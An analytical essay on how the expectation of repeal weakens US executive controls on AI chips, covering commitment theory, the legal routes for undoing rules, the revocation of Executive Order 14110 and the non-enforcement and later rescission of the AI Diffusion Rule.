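# Policy Reversal Risk and the Credibility of US Executive Controls on AI Computing Power

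## How the expectation of repeal changes behaviour, and how US rules are undone

Policy reversal risk is the perceived chance, among the people affected, that a government will withdraw, suspend or stop enforcing a rule before it has achieved its purpose. It arises wherever a government asks others to spend money now on a rule that has to last, in areas from power-plant emissions to trade sanctions. In artificial intelligence, it mainly concerns compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and therefore advanced AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Governments control these chips because the most capable AI systems need them in large numbers and only a few firms can make them, so a state that restricts their sale can slow a rival's military and other sensitive uses of AI. Chips are also easier to control than software or ideas because they are physical goods that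 officials can count and license.

The United States runs most of these controls through the executive branch. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy, and directs the president to work mainly through the Commerce Department. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, decides on export licences (permissions for particular exports) and pursues violators. None of this requires a vote in Congress, so the executive branch can act quickly, but a president or a bureau can also withdraw a control without asking Congress. Everyone affected by a control therefore has to guess how long it will last, and their guesses shape what they do while it is in force.

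### Why governments struggle to bind themselves

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be harmful or difficult for whoever made it. Even a well-meaning government can fail to make one. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a government that has a fixed goal, shares that goal with its citizens, and knows how its actions will turn out. If officials always choose whatever is best from that moment on, the result is still worse than if they had committed to a rule, because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.

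Their plainest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off with no houses there, and if everyone knew that the government would never build a dam, nobody would move in. But once the houses stand, building the dam is the sensible thing to do. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army engineers then build the dam. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient course is to let everyone copy it, but if the government always allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions.

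The algebra is short. Call policy in two periods π₁ and π₂, people's choices x₁ and x₂, and the social payoff S. When the second period comes, x₁ is already history, so the government sets π₂ where

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The plan that would have been best from the outset has one more term on the left-hand side:

∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

Tomorrow's policy can affect the choices people make today. A policymaker can ignore this effect only if people pay no attention to future policy or if their response makes no difference to the policy's payoff. Otherwise, a plan that was best in advance stops being best once others have acted on it, which economists call time inconsistency.

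A chip control could follow the same pattern. A government wants manufacturers to redesign their products and allies to pass matching laws, and both will do so only if they think the control will stay. Once they have done so, the government may find it attractive to loosen the control in return for a trade concession. Manufacturers and allies can foresee this before they act.

Kydland and Prescott held the government's goal fixed to show that the problem does not depend on politics. They also note that when elections do change the goal, as they can in the United States, a new administration immediately shifts expectations, and with them current decisions. A control can therefore lose much of its effect on election night, before any official has changed it.

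How much harm this does depends on how far institutions restrain officials. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A telephone company cannot move its network once it is laid, so a regulator can then impose worse terms on it. Levy and Spiller found that different procedures gave satisfactory results as long as something restrained arbitrary official action, and that long-term investment would not take place without such restraint. They also found that commitment may require inflexible rules, a drawback in a field where the technology changes every year. *The Institutions of Regulation* concludes from their work that the details of pricing and market entry matter only once the restraint is in place. The study covers only five countries, and telephone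 regulation differs from chip controls in an important way. A telephone company wants the government to be bound by its promise because that protects the company's investment, whereas a chip exporter would usually welcome a control's repeal. The parties with a stake in keeping the control are allies that have matched it and firms that have already paid to comply.

*The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), which Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast published under the joint name McNollgast, examines the same problem from the lawmaker's side. It distinguishes two ways an agency can depart from the bargain that created it. The agency may follow its own preferences (agency drift), or a later president or committee chair may pull it away (political drift). Procedure guards against both, since each required step makes policy harder to change and gives defenders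 of the existing rule another chance to stop the change.

McNollgast's main example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires most US agencies to consult the public, give reasons and face court review when they make or repeal a rule. Congress had passed a bill to restrain the New Deal agencies in 1940, but Roosevelt vetoed it. In 1946 the New Dealers accepted procedural limits themselves. Roosevelt was dead, a Republican presidency looked likely, and after thirteen years of Democratic presidents the New Dealers no longer feared the courts. McNollgast conclude that they wanted to "hard wire" their policies so that their successors could not easily undo them. The evidence is the timing and the voting patterns, which are consistent with this motive but don't prove it, and McNollgast accept that fairness also mattered. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins,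 Noll and Weingast, 1989) describes a similar but narrower change in 1977, when Congress rewrote the Environmental Protection Agency's procedures to require a fuller written record and clearer reasons.

Terry Moe, another political scientist, turned this into a general account of why American agencies are structured so oddly. A group that wins today knows that its opponents may run the agency tomorrow. So it writes detailed statutes, favours professional staff who will resist interference, limits political oversight and gives judges a larger role. Moe thinks these protections last because repealing a US statute means passing so many veto points that opponents can rarely do it. The protections also hamper the agency's creators, who end up with a structure they would never have chosen on technical grounds.

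De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, accepts much of Moe's account but finds that insulation is not always needed. In his model, two groups alternate in power at random, and each can destroy the other's programmes. If the gains from leaving them alone are large enough, both hold back for fear that the other would retaliate on returning to power. Greater uncertainty about who will win makes this restraint easier to sustain. When one side is the clear favourite, only the weaker side insulates its programmes. A rule can therefore last without legal protection if the parties expect to alternate in power and value their mutual restraint. This possibility is relevant to chip controls because their legal protection is weak.

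### A firm, an ally and an evader

A little arithmetic shows how much doubt it takes to change behaviour. The figures are invented, and only the way the thresholds move matters.

Suppose a firm can comply with a new control now at a cost K, or wait until it knows whether the rule has survived. If the rule survives, late compliance costs K + d, where d covers rushed work, lost sales and a place at the back of the licence queue. If the rule goes, the firm pays nothing. With a probability p of repeal, waiting costs (1 − p)(K + d) on average, and the firm complies now only if that exceeds K, which means that

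p < d / (K + d).

With K = 100 and d = 20, the threshold is 20/120, or about 17%, so a firm that gives the rule an 82% chance of surviving will still wait. At a repeal probability of 40%, waiting costs 72 on average, against 100 for complying at once. The difference of 28 is the value of the option to wait, which comes from putting off a cost the firm could not recover. The threshold depends heavily on the penalty for delay, rising to 33% when d is 50 and to 50% when d is 100. If there is no penalty, the firm waits whenever it sees any chance of repeal.

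Suppose an allied government would lose 10 in exports by matching the control. The shared benefit is worth 15 to it, but only if Washington keeps its own control, since a control that one major supplier has dropped does little to restrict anyone's access. The ally joins if 15(1 − p) is more than 10, where p is the chance of reversal, so p must be below one third. It expects a net gain of 2 if the chance of reversal is 20%, and a net loss of 1 if it is 40%. A higher cost or a smaller benefit lowers the threshold quickly. If matching costs 13, a 14% chance of reversal is already too high for the ally to join.

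An evader, such as a broker who ships chips through a third country, cares less about whether the rule stays in the regulations than about whether anyone will still punish a breach. If evasion gains the broker 10, the fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 15%, the expected fine is 15 and evasion does not pay. If the broker thinks the authorities will let a detected breach go with probability q, the expected fine falls to 15(1 − q), and evasion pays once q exceeds one third. Better detection can partly make up for weaker credibility, and vice versa. Doubling the chance of detection to 30% raises the threshold to two thirds, while at 10% the expected fine only equals the gain even if every detected breach is punished.

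The model leaves out several factors. Some firms comply early because doing so gives them a better chance of shaping the rule's details, or because customers want to see it. Others may buy ahead if they expect the control to tighten. The next administration may also restore a repealed rule, and a firm that had dismantled its compliance system would then have to pay for it again. Washington can press or compensate an ally, which changes the 10 and the 15 in the model. Evaders risk prison and the loss of American suppliers as well as a fine.

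The largest omission is probably that p depends on what firms do. If most firms wait, the industry will not be ready by the deadline, and postponing the rule becomes reasonable, much as building the dam did once the houses were there. If most comply, they will have spent money on the rule and will have a motive to defend it against rivals who spent nothing. The same control could then last or collapse depending on what firms believed at the start.

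### How each kind of measure comes undone

So p depends on how hard a measure is to withdraw, which varies greatly with the legal instrument. In the table, "ordinary agency rule" means a regulation from an agency to which the Administrative Procedure Act fully applies. The speeds are approximate.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Steps | Speed | Who can sue over its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
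| Executive order | The president | A new order | A day | Hardly anyone directly; people harmed can challenge what an agency then does |
| Guidance | The agency that issued it | Withdrawal, normally without public comment | Days | Few, since guidance is not meant to create binding rights |
| Export licence | BIS | Revocation, suspension or new conditions | Days | The licence holder, on very narrow grounds |
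| BIS rule | BIS; Congress | A final rule, with advance notice to two congressional committees | Days to weeks | Affected firms, if BIS exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution |
| Ordinary agency rule | The agency; Congress | Proposal, public comment, reasoned final rule, usually a 30-day wait | Often a year or more | Those whom the repeal injures, under the Administrative Procedure Act |
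| Statute | Congress and the president, or two thirds of both houses over a veto | A new law | Months to years, often never | Those harmed, on constitutional grounds |
| Agreement with allies | Usually the president; the ally on its own side | Notice of withdrawal, or simply ceasing to act on it | Days to months | In practice nobody in a US court |

The president is not legally an "agency", so neither the Administrative Procedure Act nor the Congressional Review Act covers presidential actions. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that repealing an ordinary rule requires the same process as issuing one. Draft rules lack this protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), every recent president who took over from the other party froze them in the first days, which is one reason departing administrations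 hurry to finish their rules. An agency can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it.

Congress can also overturn rules quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must submit new rules to both houses before they take effect, and for a limited time Congress can strike one down by joint resolution. Ordinary bills often die in the Senate because a minority can hold them up, but these resolutions are harder to block. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) explains that thirty senators can pull a resolution out of committee, debate is limited to ten hours, amendments are not allowed and a simple majority is enough to pass it. If the president signs the resolution, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

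The president can veto the resolution, though, and will seldom sign one that overturns a rule the same administration has just made, or its repeal of an older rule. The Act is most useful when a new president and a friendly Congress want to overturn rules from the last months of the previous administration, which it expressly lets them do. In the 28 years to October 2024, twenty resolutions became law. The Act therefore raises the risk of reversal for rules issued late in a presidential term, but does little to protect good rules from repeal.

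Courts do more to protect an ordinary rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, largely because the agency had never considered keeping a requirement for airbags alone. Under the test from that case, an agency must look at the relevant data and explain its choice satisfactorily, whether it is making a rule or removing one. *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) concerned the broadcasting regulator's decision to treat a single fleeting swear word as indecent after years of letting such words pass. A lower court had demanded a fuller explanation because the policy was new, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an agency need not prove a new policy better than the old one. The agency must ordinarily show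 that it knows it is changing course, and the new policy must be lawful and supported by good reasons. Sometimes the agency must also address facts it found earlier or "reliance interests", meaning the plans and investments that people made because of the old policy.

A new administration can thus repeal an ordinary rule if it follows the required steps, but these take time and the repeal can fail in court. Reliance also matters for the firm in the model, because each company that complies early with an ordinary rule adds slightly to the reliance interests the agency must address if it later repeals the rule.

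Agencies can try to skip notice and comment. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe wide use of the Act's exceptions, especially the one for "good cause", which courts have read as an emergency measure. Agencies often pair it with an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once and invites comments afterwards. By one count they cite, about 60% of interim final rules since the early 1990s were never finalised. They also cite a finding that about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had no notice and comment, but without a comparable figure for earlier years, it is unclear how much of this is new. Their stronger point is that a repeal that takes effect immediately may achieve its aim before a judge reviews it. Some judges have pushed back. A district court threw out parts of a February 2026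 rule on immigration appeals and refused to apply the foreign affairs exception, and the government has appealed.

### The export-control exemption

BIS does not need the exceptions, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, exempts export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review, with narrow carve-outs. BIS can therefore issue, suspend or repeal a control without proposing the change first. The president must still notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance of proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons, but that clause gives the committees no power to stop a change.

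In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved quickly to extend its suspension of a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies, which was about to come back into force. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) reached the Federal Register office on the afternoon of 5 November and took effect on 9 November. In it, BIS cited the ECRA exemption and stated that it had not considered the comments already received on the underlying rule. An environmental regulator that did the same could seldom expect to win the resulting lawsuit.

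The Export Administration Act of 1979 contained a similar exemption, and a review by the National Academies called it the only major export-control statute to exempt the Commerce Department from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the older text, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also stated Congress's intent that new controls should, where practicable, first be proposed for public comment. Section 4821 has no such passage. Because the passage covered only the imposing of controls, it would not have slowed a repeal, and its loss matters more to exporters than to anyone who wants controls to last. When the State Department declared in March 2025 that trade matters fell under the foreign-affairs exception, a former official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025)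 expected little immediate change for export rules, because they were already exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act.

A plaintiff can still argue in court that BIS acted *ultra vires*, beyond the powers that Congress gave it, or that it violated the Constitution, but such claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), a cotton-spinning company in Xinjiang sought a preliminary injunction against its placement on the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that American exporters may not freely supply. It argued that BIS had exceeded its authority, and lost in both the district court and the appeals court. Moloney (2025) describes Entity List decisions in general as opaque, slow to reverse and subject to little judicial review. These disputes come from parties who want a control lifted. A company or ally that wanted a court to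 restore a withdrawn control would have the same narrow grounds, and would probably also find it difficult to show that the withdrawal had injured it in a way a court could repair.

Congress can still review export-control rules under the Congressional Review Act, which ECRA leaves in force. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, the GAO, treats even an announcement that BIS will not enforce a chip rule as a rule that Congress can review. But the president can veto a resolution of disapproval, so the Act does little to restrain a determined president. A statute that sets the controls themselves would be a firmer check, and members of Congress have introduced bills to do this.

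In McNollgast's terms, ordinary procedure favours whatever rule already exists. Export controls largely lack that advantage, so lessons from other fields may not apply to them directly. Suppose there is a 60% chance that officials will want to repeal a rule, and that courts block half of all attempted repeals. The chance of a lasting repeal is then 30% for an ordinary rule. A firm that would pay 100 to comply now, or 150 if it waits and the rule survives, should comply, because waiting makes sense only if the chance of repeal is above 33%. For a chip control without court review, the chance is close to 60%, so the same firm should wait.

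A power company that keeps cutting emissions after a president announces a repeal may be relying on the courts, which have overturned several environmental repeals. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence that chip firms, which have little such protection, would do the same. Evidence that firms hesitate under ordinary rules can be applied to chip firms more safely, since firms that hesitate even when courts can block a repeal should hesitate at least as much when courts are unlikely to. The American sanctions on the Soviet Union in the early 1980s are a closer comparison in this respect. They rested on the 1979 Act, so the firms and allies they affected also faced a government that could reverse itself with hardly any court review.

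## Training-run reports and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Trump administration undid two Biden administration measures on AI computing power in different ways. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his new term, which ended the reporting duty immediately. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued a week earlier, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. This left exporters unsure which controls still applied and exposed to penalties that a later government could still seek.

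### Reports on the largest training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups. Companies building the most powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

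The order set provisional reporting thresholds that Commerce could revise. A model had to be reported if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real training runs are well below the theoretical maximum, and at a third of it the run would take about five weeks. The government would therefore learn of any cluster that could train a reportable model in about a month, possibly before anyone had used it to do so.

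Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defence and lets the government demand information about industrial capacity. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to require reports on training runs under the Act. Critics objected that Congress had never meant the Act for overseeing software. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed.

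Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in a list of 78 Biden actions. No company had reason to sue over being freed from a reporting duty. BIS never completed its draft rule, which would have been slightly harder to remove than the order. The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the rulemaking sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, much as ECRA does for export controls, but it normally requires thirty days of public comment. A new administration would almost certainly have repealed the rule, but would have needed some weeks to do it.

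The revocation of Order 14110 fits a broader pattern. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) used survival analysis to study how long executive orders issued since the late 1930s lasted. Orders were more likely to be revoked when the sitting president was ideologically far from the one who had signed them. Many executive orders concern routine administration and give a successor no reason to revoke them, so the average order is a poor guide to how long a contested one will last. Order 14110 was contested from the start, and Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke it.

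Companies lost little when the order was revoked, because reporting had required little of them. In the terms of the earlier model, K was small. A firm that can meet a legal demand with a few forms has little reason to wait and see whether the demand will be repealed, so the expectation of repeal probably did much less damage here than it would to a control that forces firms to redesign a product. The government, however, lost its standing right to learn of large training runs.

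California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the revoked order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define the models they cover. A president can't revoke these statutes, though Congress could override them. The laws mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They don't recreate the federal reports on planned training runs or computing clusters.

### A licence for every destination

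The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the chips themselves. Older controls required licences for advanced chips going to China and a range of other countries of concern, and for Chinese firms' units anywhere. A local company in Malaysia or Brazil could buy chips without a licence and pass them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* closed this route by requiring a licence for every destination and exempting the trusted ones.

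The exemptions sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and firms based there could keep buying with few limits. China and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence. The middle tier contained more than a hundred countries, including Singapore, Poland, Switzerland, Israel and the Gulf states.

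BIS capped each middle-tier country at about 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, scores about 15,800, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count against the cap. A middle-tier government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Large cloud companies from the top tier could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least three quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

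BIS also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Order 14110, and left out models whose weights anyone can download.

All of this depended on whether others expected the caps to last. A middle-tier government that signed an agreement to double its quota would gain nothing if the quota were abolished, but would still have accepted new obligations. This risk was hard to overlook because BIS put the rule into effect on 13 January 2025, one week before the presidential handover, and published it two days later. Exporters had 120 days to comply, until 15 May, and some provisions for data centres did not take effect until January 2026.

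The delay gave firms time to prepare, which a system of this size needed. But it also meant that the Biden administration would never enforce any of the rule's requirements. Until 15 May, firms faced no penalty for doing nothing, so even a small chance of repeal was reason enough to wait. Shorter deadlines might have brought some firms into compliance before the new officials had settled in, but with more confusion and more anger abroad.

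### A press release two days before the deadline

On 13 May 2025 Commerce announced in a press release that it had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and promised to formally rescind and replace it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes that the web version of the release describes the rescission as "announced", while the PDF, dated a day earlier, describes it as "initiated". Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete.

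BIS could have finished rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule in days, because it is exempt from notice and comment. It eventually rescinded the rule in November 2026 with a single document that took effect on publication. Legal procedure therefore explains little of the eighteen-month delay. More likely, Commerce had tied the rescission to a replacement that the administration had not yet agreed on.

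In daily business, most exporters saw little difference between a suspended rule and a repealed one. They shipped without the licences that the Diffusion Rule would have required, and BIS did not object. The requirement remained in law, though, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, took up the issue in November 2025 by asking GAO whether the press release was itself a rule.

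### GAO's decision and the absence of a vote

If the press release was a rule, Commerce should have sent it to Congress under the Congressional Review Act before acting on it. Pillsbury, a law firm that advised exporters on the decision, notes that BIS never did.

GAO treated the announcement's two parts separately. The planned rescission was not yet open to review because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. The instruction not to enforce was reviewable because it was already complete. GAO found that the instruction met each part of the statutory definition of a rule, since it came from an agency, applied to every regulated party, had future effect and put a policy into practice. GAO also concluded that Commerce had used its own statutory powers rather than merely passing on a presidential decision, which would have put the announcement outside the Act.

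Commerce argued that the press release was a first step and that the Act covers only final actions. It relied on a test from *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 appeals court case, under which an action is final when it ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. GAO answered that the test determines when a private party may go to court, not when Congress may review an agency's action. GAO also found that the instruction was not provisional, because Commerce had not asked for comments on it or named any procedure in which it was a step.

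Commerce's better argument was that GAO should treat the department's action as an exercise of enforcement discretion. GAO had previously held that some agency choices about which violations to pursue are not reviewable rules. When the Justice Department adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting illegal entry in 2018, GAO treated the policy as a reallocation of effort because immigration law already defined the offence. In 2024, GAO took a similar view of a twelve-month grace period for student borrowers, who still owed their payments and kept accruing interest.

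GAO saw the Diffusion Rule policy as reaching further. The borrowers' debts had stayed in force during the grace period, whereas the rule's licensing, reporting and compliance duties stopped operating for everyone at once. GAO compared the press release with a January 2026 decision about a credit union regulator that had used a press statement to drop a requirement to report certain fees. GAO also cited Commerce's statement to it that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the policy was an internal matter.

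An agency could get much the same result as Commerce did by quietly assigning no staff to a rule, which would leave GAO no announcement to review. The decision therefore gives administrations some reason to say less. Firms would then know less too, and would regain some of the caution that a public announcement removes.

GAO published its decision on 12 May 2026, a year after the press release. GAO has no power to suspend Commerce's action or make it submit a rule, and most judges have read the Act as barring courts from reviewing failures to comply with it. The decision could have an effect only through the Senate. On 21 May 2025, senators had voted 51 to 46 on a point of order by the majority leader, John Thune. According to the bill tracker Legilist, the vote confirmed that a resolution against any action GAO has found to be a rule qualifies for the fast track.

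On 18 May 2026, the Congressional Record printed the decision at Warren's request. The Senate normally counts its time limits for an unsubmitted rule from that printing. There is no sign that any member introduced a resolution against the press release, and neither chamber voted on one.

The silence is a little surprising, because only two months earlier Warren and several colleagues had introduced the U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) against BIS's suspension of a different rule, on blacklisted companies' affiliates. One likely reason is that a resolution would have achieved little. Trump could have vetoed it, and even a successful one would have cancelled only the announcement. The Diffusion Rule would have stayed in the regulations either way, and Congress cannot use the Act to make officials open investigations.

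### What exporters risked

The government had assured exporters that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule still required licences. Pillsbury warned clients in May 2026 that it remained legally in effect and advised them to keep checking transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a shipment from May 2025 would stay open to prosecution until May 2030, and one from early November 2026 until November 2031. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, so even the earliest shipments would remain open to prosecution for sixteen months under a president who had made no promise about them.

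ECRA allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. As a rough calculation, if a company earns a 20% margin on a shipment and expects the maximum fine whenever the government brings a case, shipping is profitable on average if the chance of a case is below 10%. At a 50% margin, the limit is 25%. The real chance was almost certainly lower than either figure, because a company that followed its regulator's public instruction could cite that instruction in its defense, and a judge would probably be sympathetic. Pillsbury itself accepts that companies arguably relied on the press release. Law firms also earn money from caution, so their warnings probably overstate the risk to clients.

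The risk spread beyond the seller, though. Pillsbury points to General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, finance, service or otherwise deal in an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. A data-centre operator, lender or repair contractor could therefore face liability over a sale it had no part in. These firms earn much less from each chip than its manufacturer does, so a small chance of liability matters more to them.

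Uncertainty about an older control mattered more in practice. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the section of the regulations that contained the new worldwide requirement. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the new framework, leaving firms unsure whether the older requirement, now part of it, still applied.

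A formal repeal would have avoided the problem, because BIS would have had to write out the remaining text and restore the old requirement. A press release left readers to work out the boundary, and some had an interest in drawing it generously. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes confusion across the industry over how to apply the policy and the possibility of inadvertent violations.

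The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered only after a year. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that Chinese-owned units outside China had needed a licence all along. Beijing criticised the move, but *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new curb. In mid-June BIS added that the guidance also covered servers and other products that contain the chips.

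Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the guidance did not require data centres that might have received chips without a valid licence to stop using or servicing them, at least until further notice from BIS. This was reasonable toward firms that had misread the press release in good faith, but it also let any Chinese-owned data centre that had bought chips during the year of doubt keep running them, even if the buyer had knowingly taken a chance on the unclear rules.

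### The foundry gap

Warren found that the press release had also weakened a control on foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. In 2024 it emerged that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, had used an intermediary to order chips from the largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC apparently did not know the chips were for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the day after the Diffusion Rule. It requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip belongs to the most tightly controlled category unless the designer is a vetted company or other evidence shows that the chip is less powerful.

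A presumption of this sort only places a chip in a category. Whether the chip then needs a licence depends on where it is going, and the Diffusion Rule supplied that part of the system by requiring licences worldwide. In a letter of 17 July 2026 to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, Warren pointed out that once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip was of the most powerful kind and still ship it without a licence to an unvetted customer in a third country such as Singapore or Malaysia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

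Kessler had testified that a manufacturer supplying advanced chips to a Chinese front company would break US law. This was correct, because the 2023 control covers Chinese-owned companies everywhere. But that control helps only if the foundry knows, or ought to know, that its customer is a front. The Huawei scheme succeeded because the intermediary looked like an ordinary customer. A licence requirement for the destination does not depend on the foundry detecting the front, since officials can examine the customer before anything ships.

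Warren's account of the mechanism is persuasive, but the evidence of actual harm is thin. The letter quotes press reporting that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number" of high-end chips to reach Beijing, which does not establish that any have. Warren also points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first uploaded its June answers under a file name referring to the foundry rule and later renamed the file. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) concerns products that contain controlled chips and does not address foundries. Officials may have prepared an answer on foundries and dropped it, or the original file name may have been a clerical error. Warren asked for the drafts, along with foundries' quarterly reports and any letters BIS had sent them since May 2025.

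Foundries may have kept vetting customers anyway. TSMC in particular had strong reason not to test whether the regulator would enforce the rule, since press reports had put its possible fine over the Huawei chips at $1 billion or more. The gap was probably most dangerous among smaller packagers and manufacturers, which had less to lose.

### The formal rescission and the new licence requirements

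The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule's main purpose was to control Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad, but it also rescinded the worldwide licence requirement, the licence exceptions built around it and the control on model weights. The new rule states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

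The repeal was incomplete. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS kept the 2025 rule's exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a provision covering foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. BIS restored the older licence requirements for China and other countries of concern and added five countries where it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need the licence for these five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

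The table compares the treatment of the most powerful chips over the whole period. It leaves out small orders and special authorisations.

| Buyer | Before January 2025 | Diffusion Rule as written | In practice, May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm in Japan | No licence | Exempt | No licence | No licence |
| Polish firm in Poland | No licence | Licence, within a country cap | No licence | No licence |
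| Malaysian firm in Malaysia | No licence | Licence, within a country cap | No licence | Licence |
| American firm in Malaysia | No licence | Licence or general authorisation | No licence | No licence, but reports |
| Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia | Licence | Licence, normally refused | Licence, though many doubted it until May 2026 | Licence |

BIS also tightened the foundry presumption, so a chip designer in a country that faces a licence requirement now has fewer ways to show that its chip is less powerful than presumed. Together with the five-country requirement, this appears to close most of the gap Warren described for Singapore and Malaysia. A front company in a country outside the licensed groups would still face only the control on Chinese ownership, which it could evade if its ownership were well disguised.

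BIS and the chip industry see the May 2025 decision to rescind the Diffusion Rule as a correction. The rule had capped chip purchases by companies in more than a hundred countries, several of them American allies, and implied that Washington did not fully trust their governments. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and partner countries protested before the announcement. Commerce argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries placed in its second tier. On this view, the new controls are better than the old ones because they target five countries with a specific smuggling problem and spare the rest. The administration also struck separate chip deals with Gulf governments, which would have been harder under fixed caps.

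The other reading is that the decision removed a working control without replacing it. Senators from both parties shared this concern. In July 2025 Warren and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the State and Commerce secretaries to reinstate parts of the Diffusion Rule, in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The November rule partly supports their position. All five countries newly subject to licensing had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, so the administration ended up requiring licences for places where it had earlier declined to enforce them.

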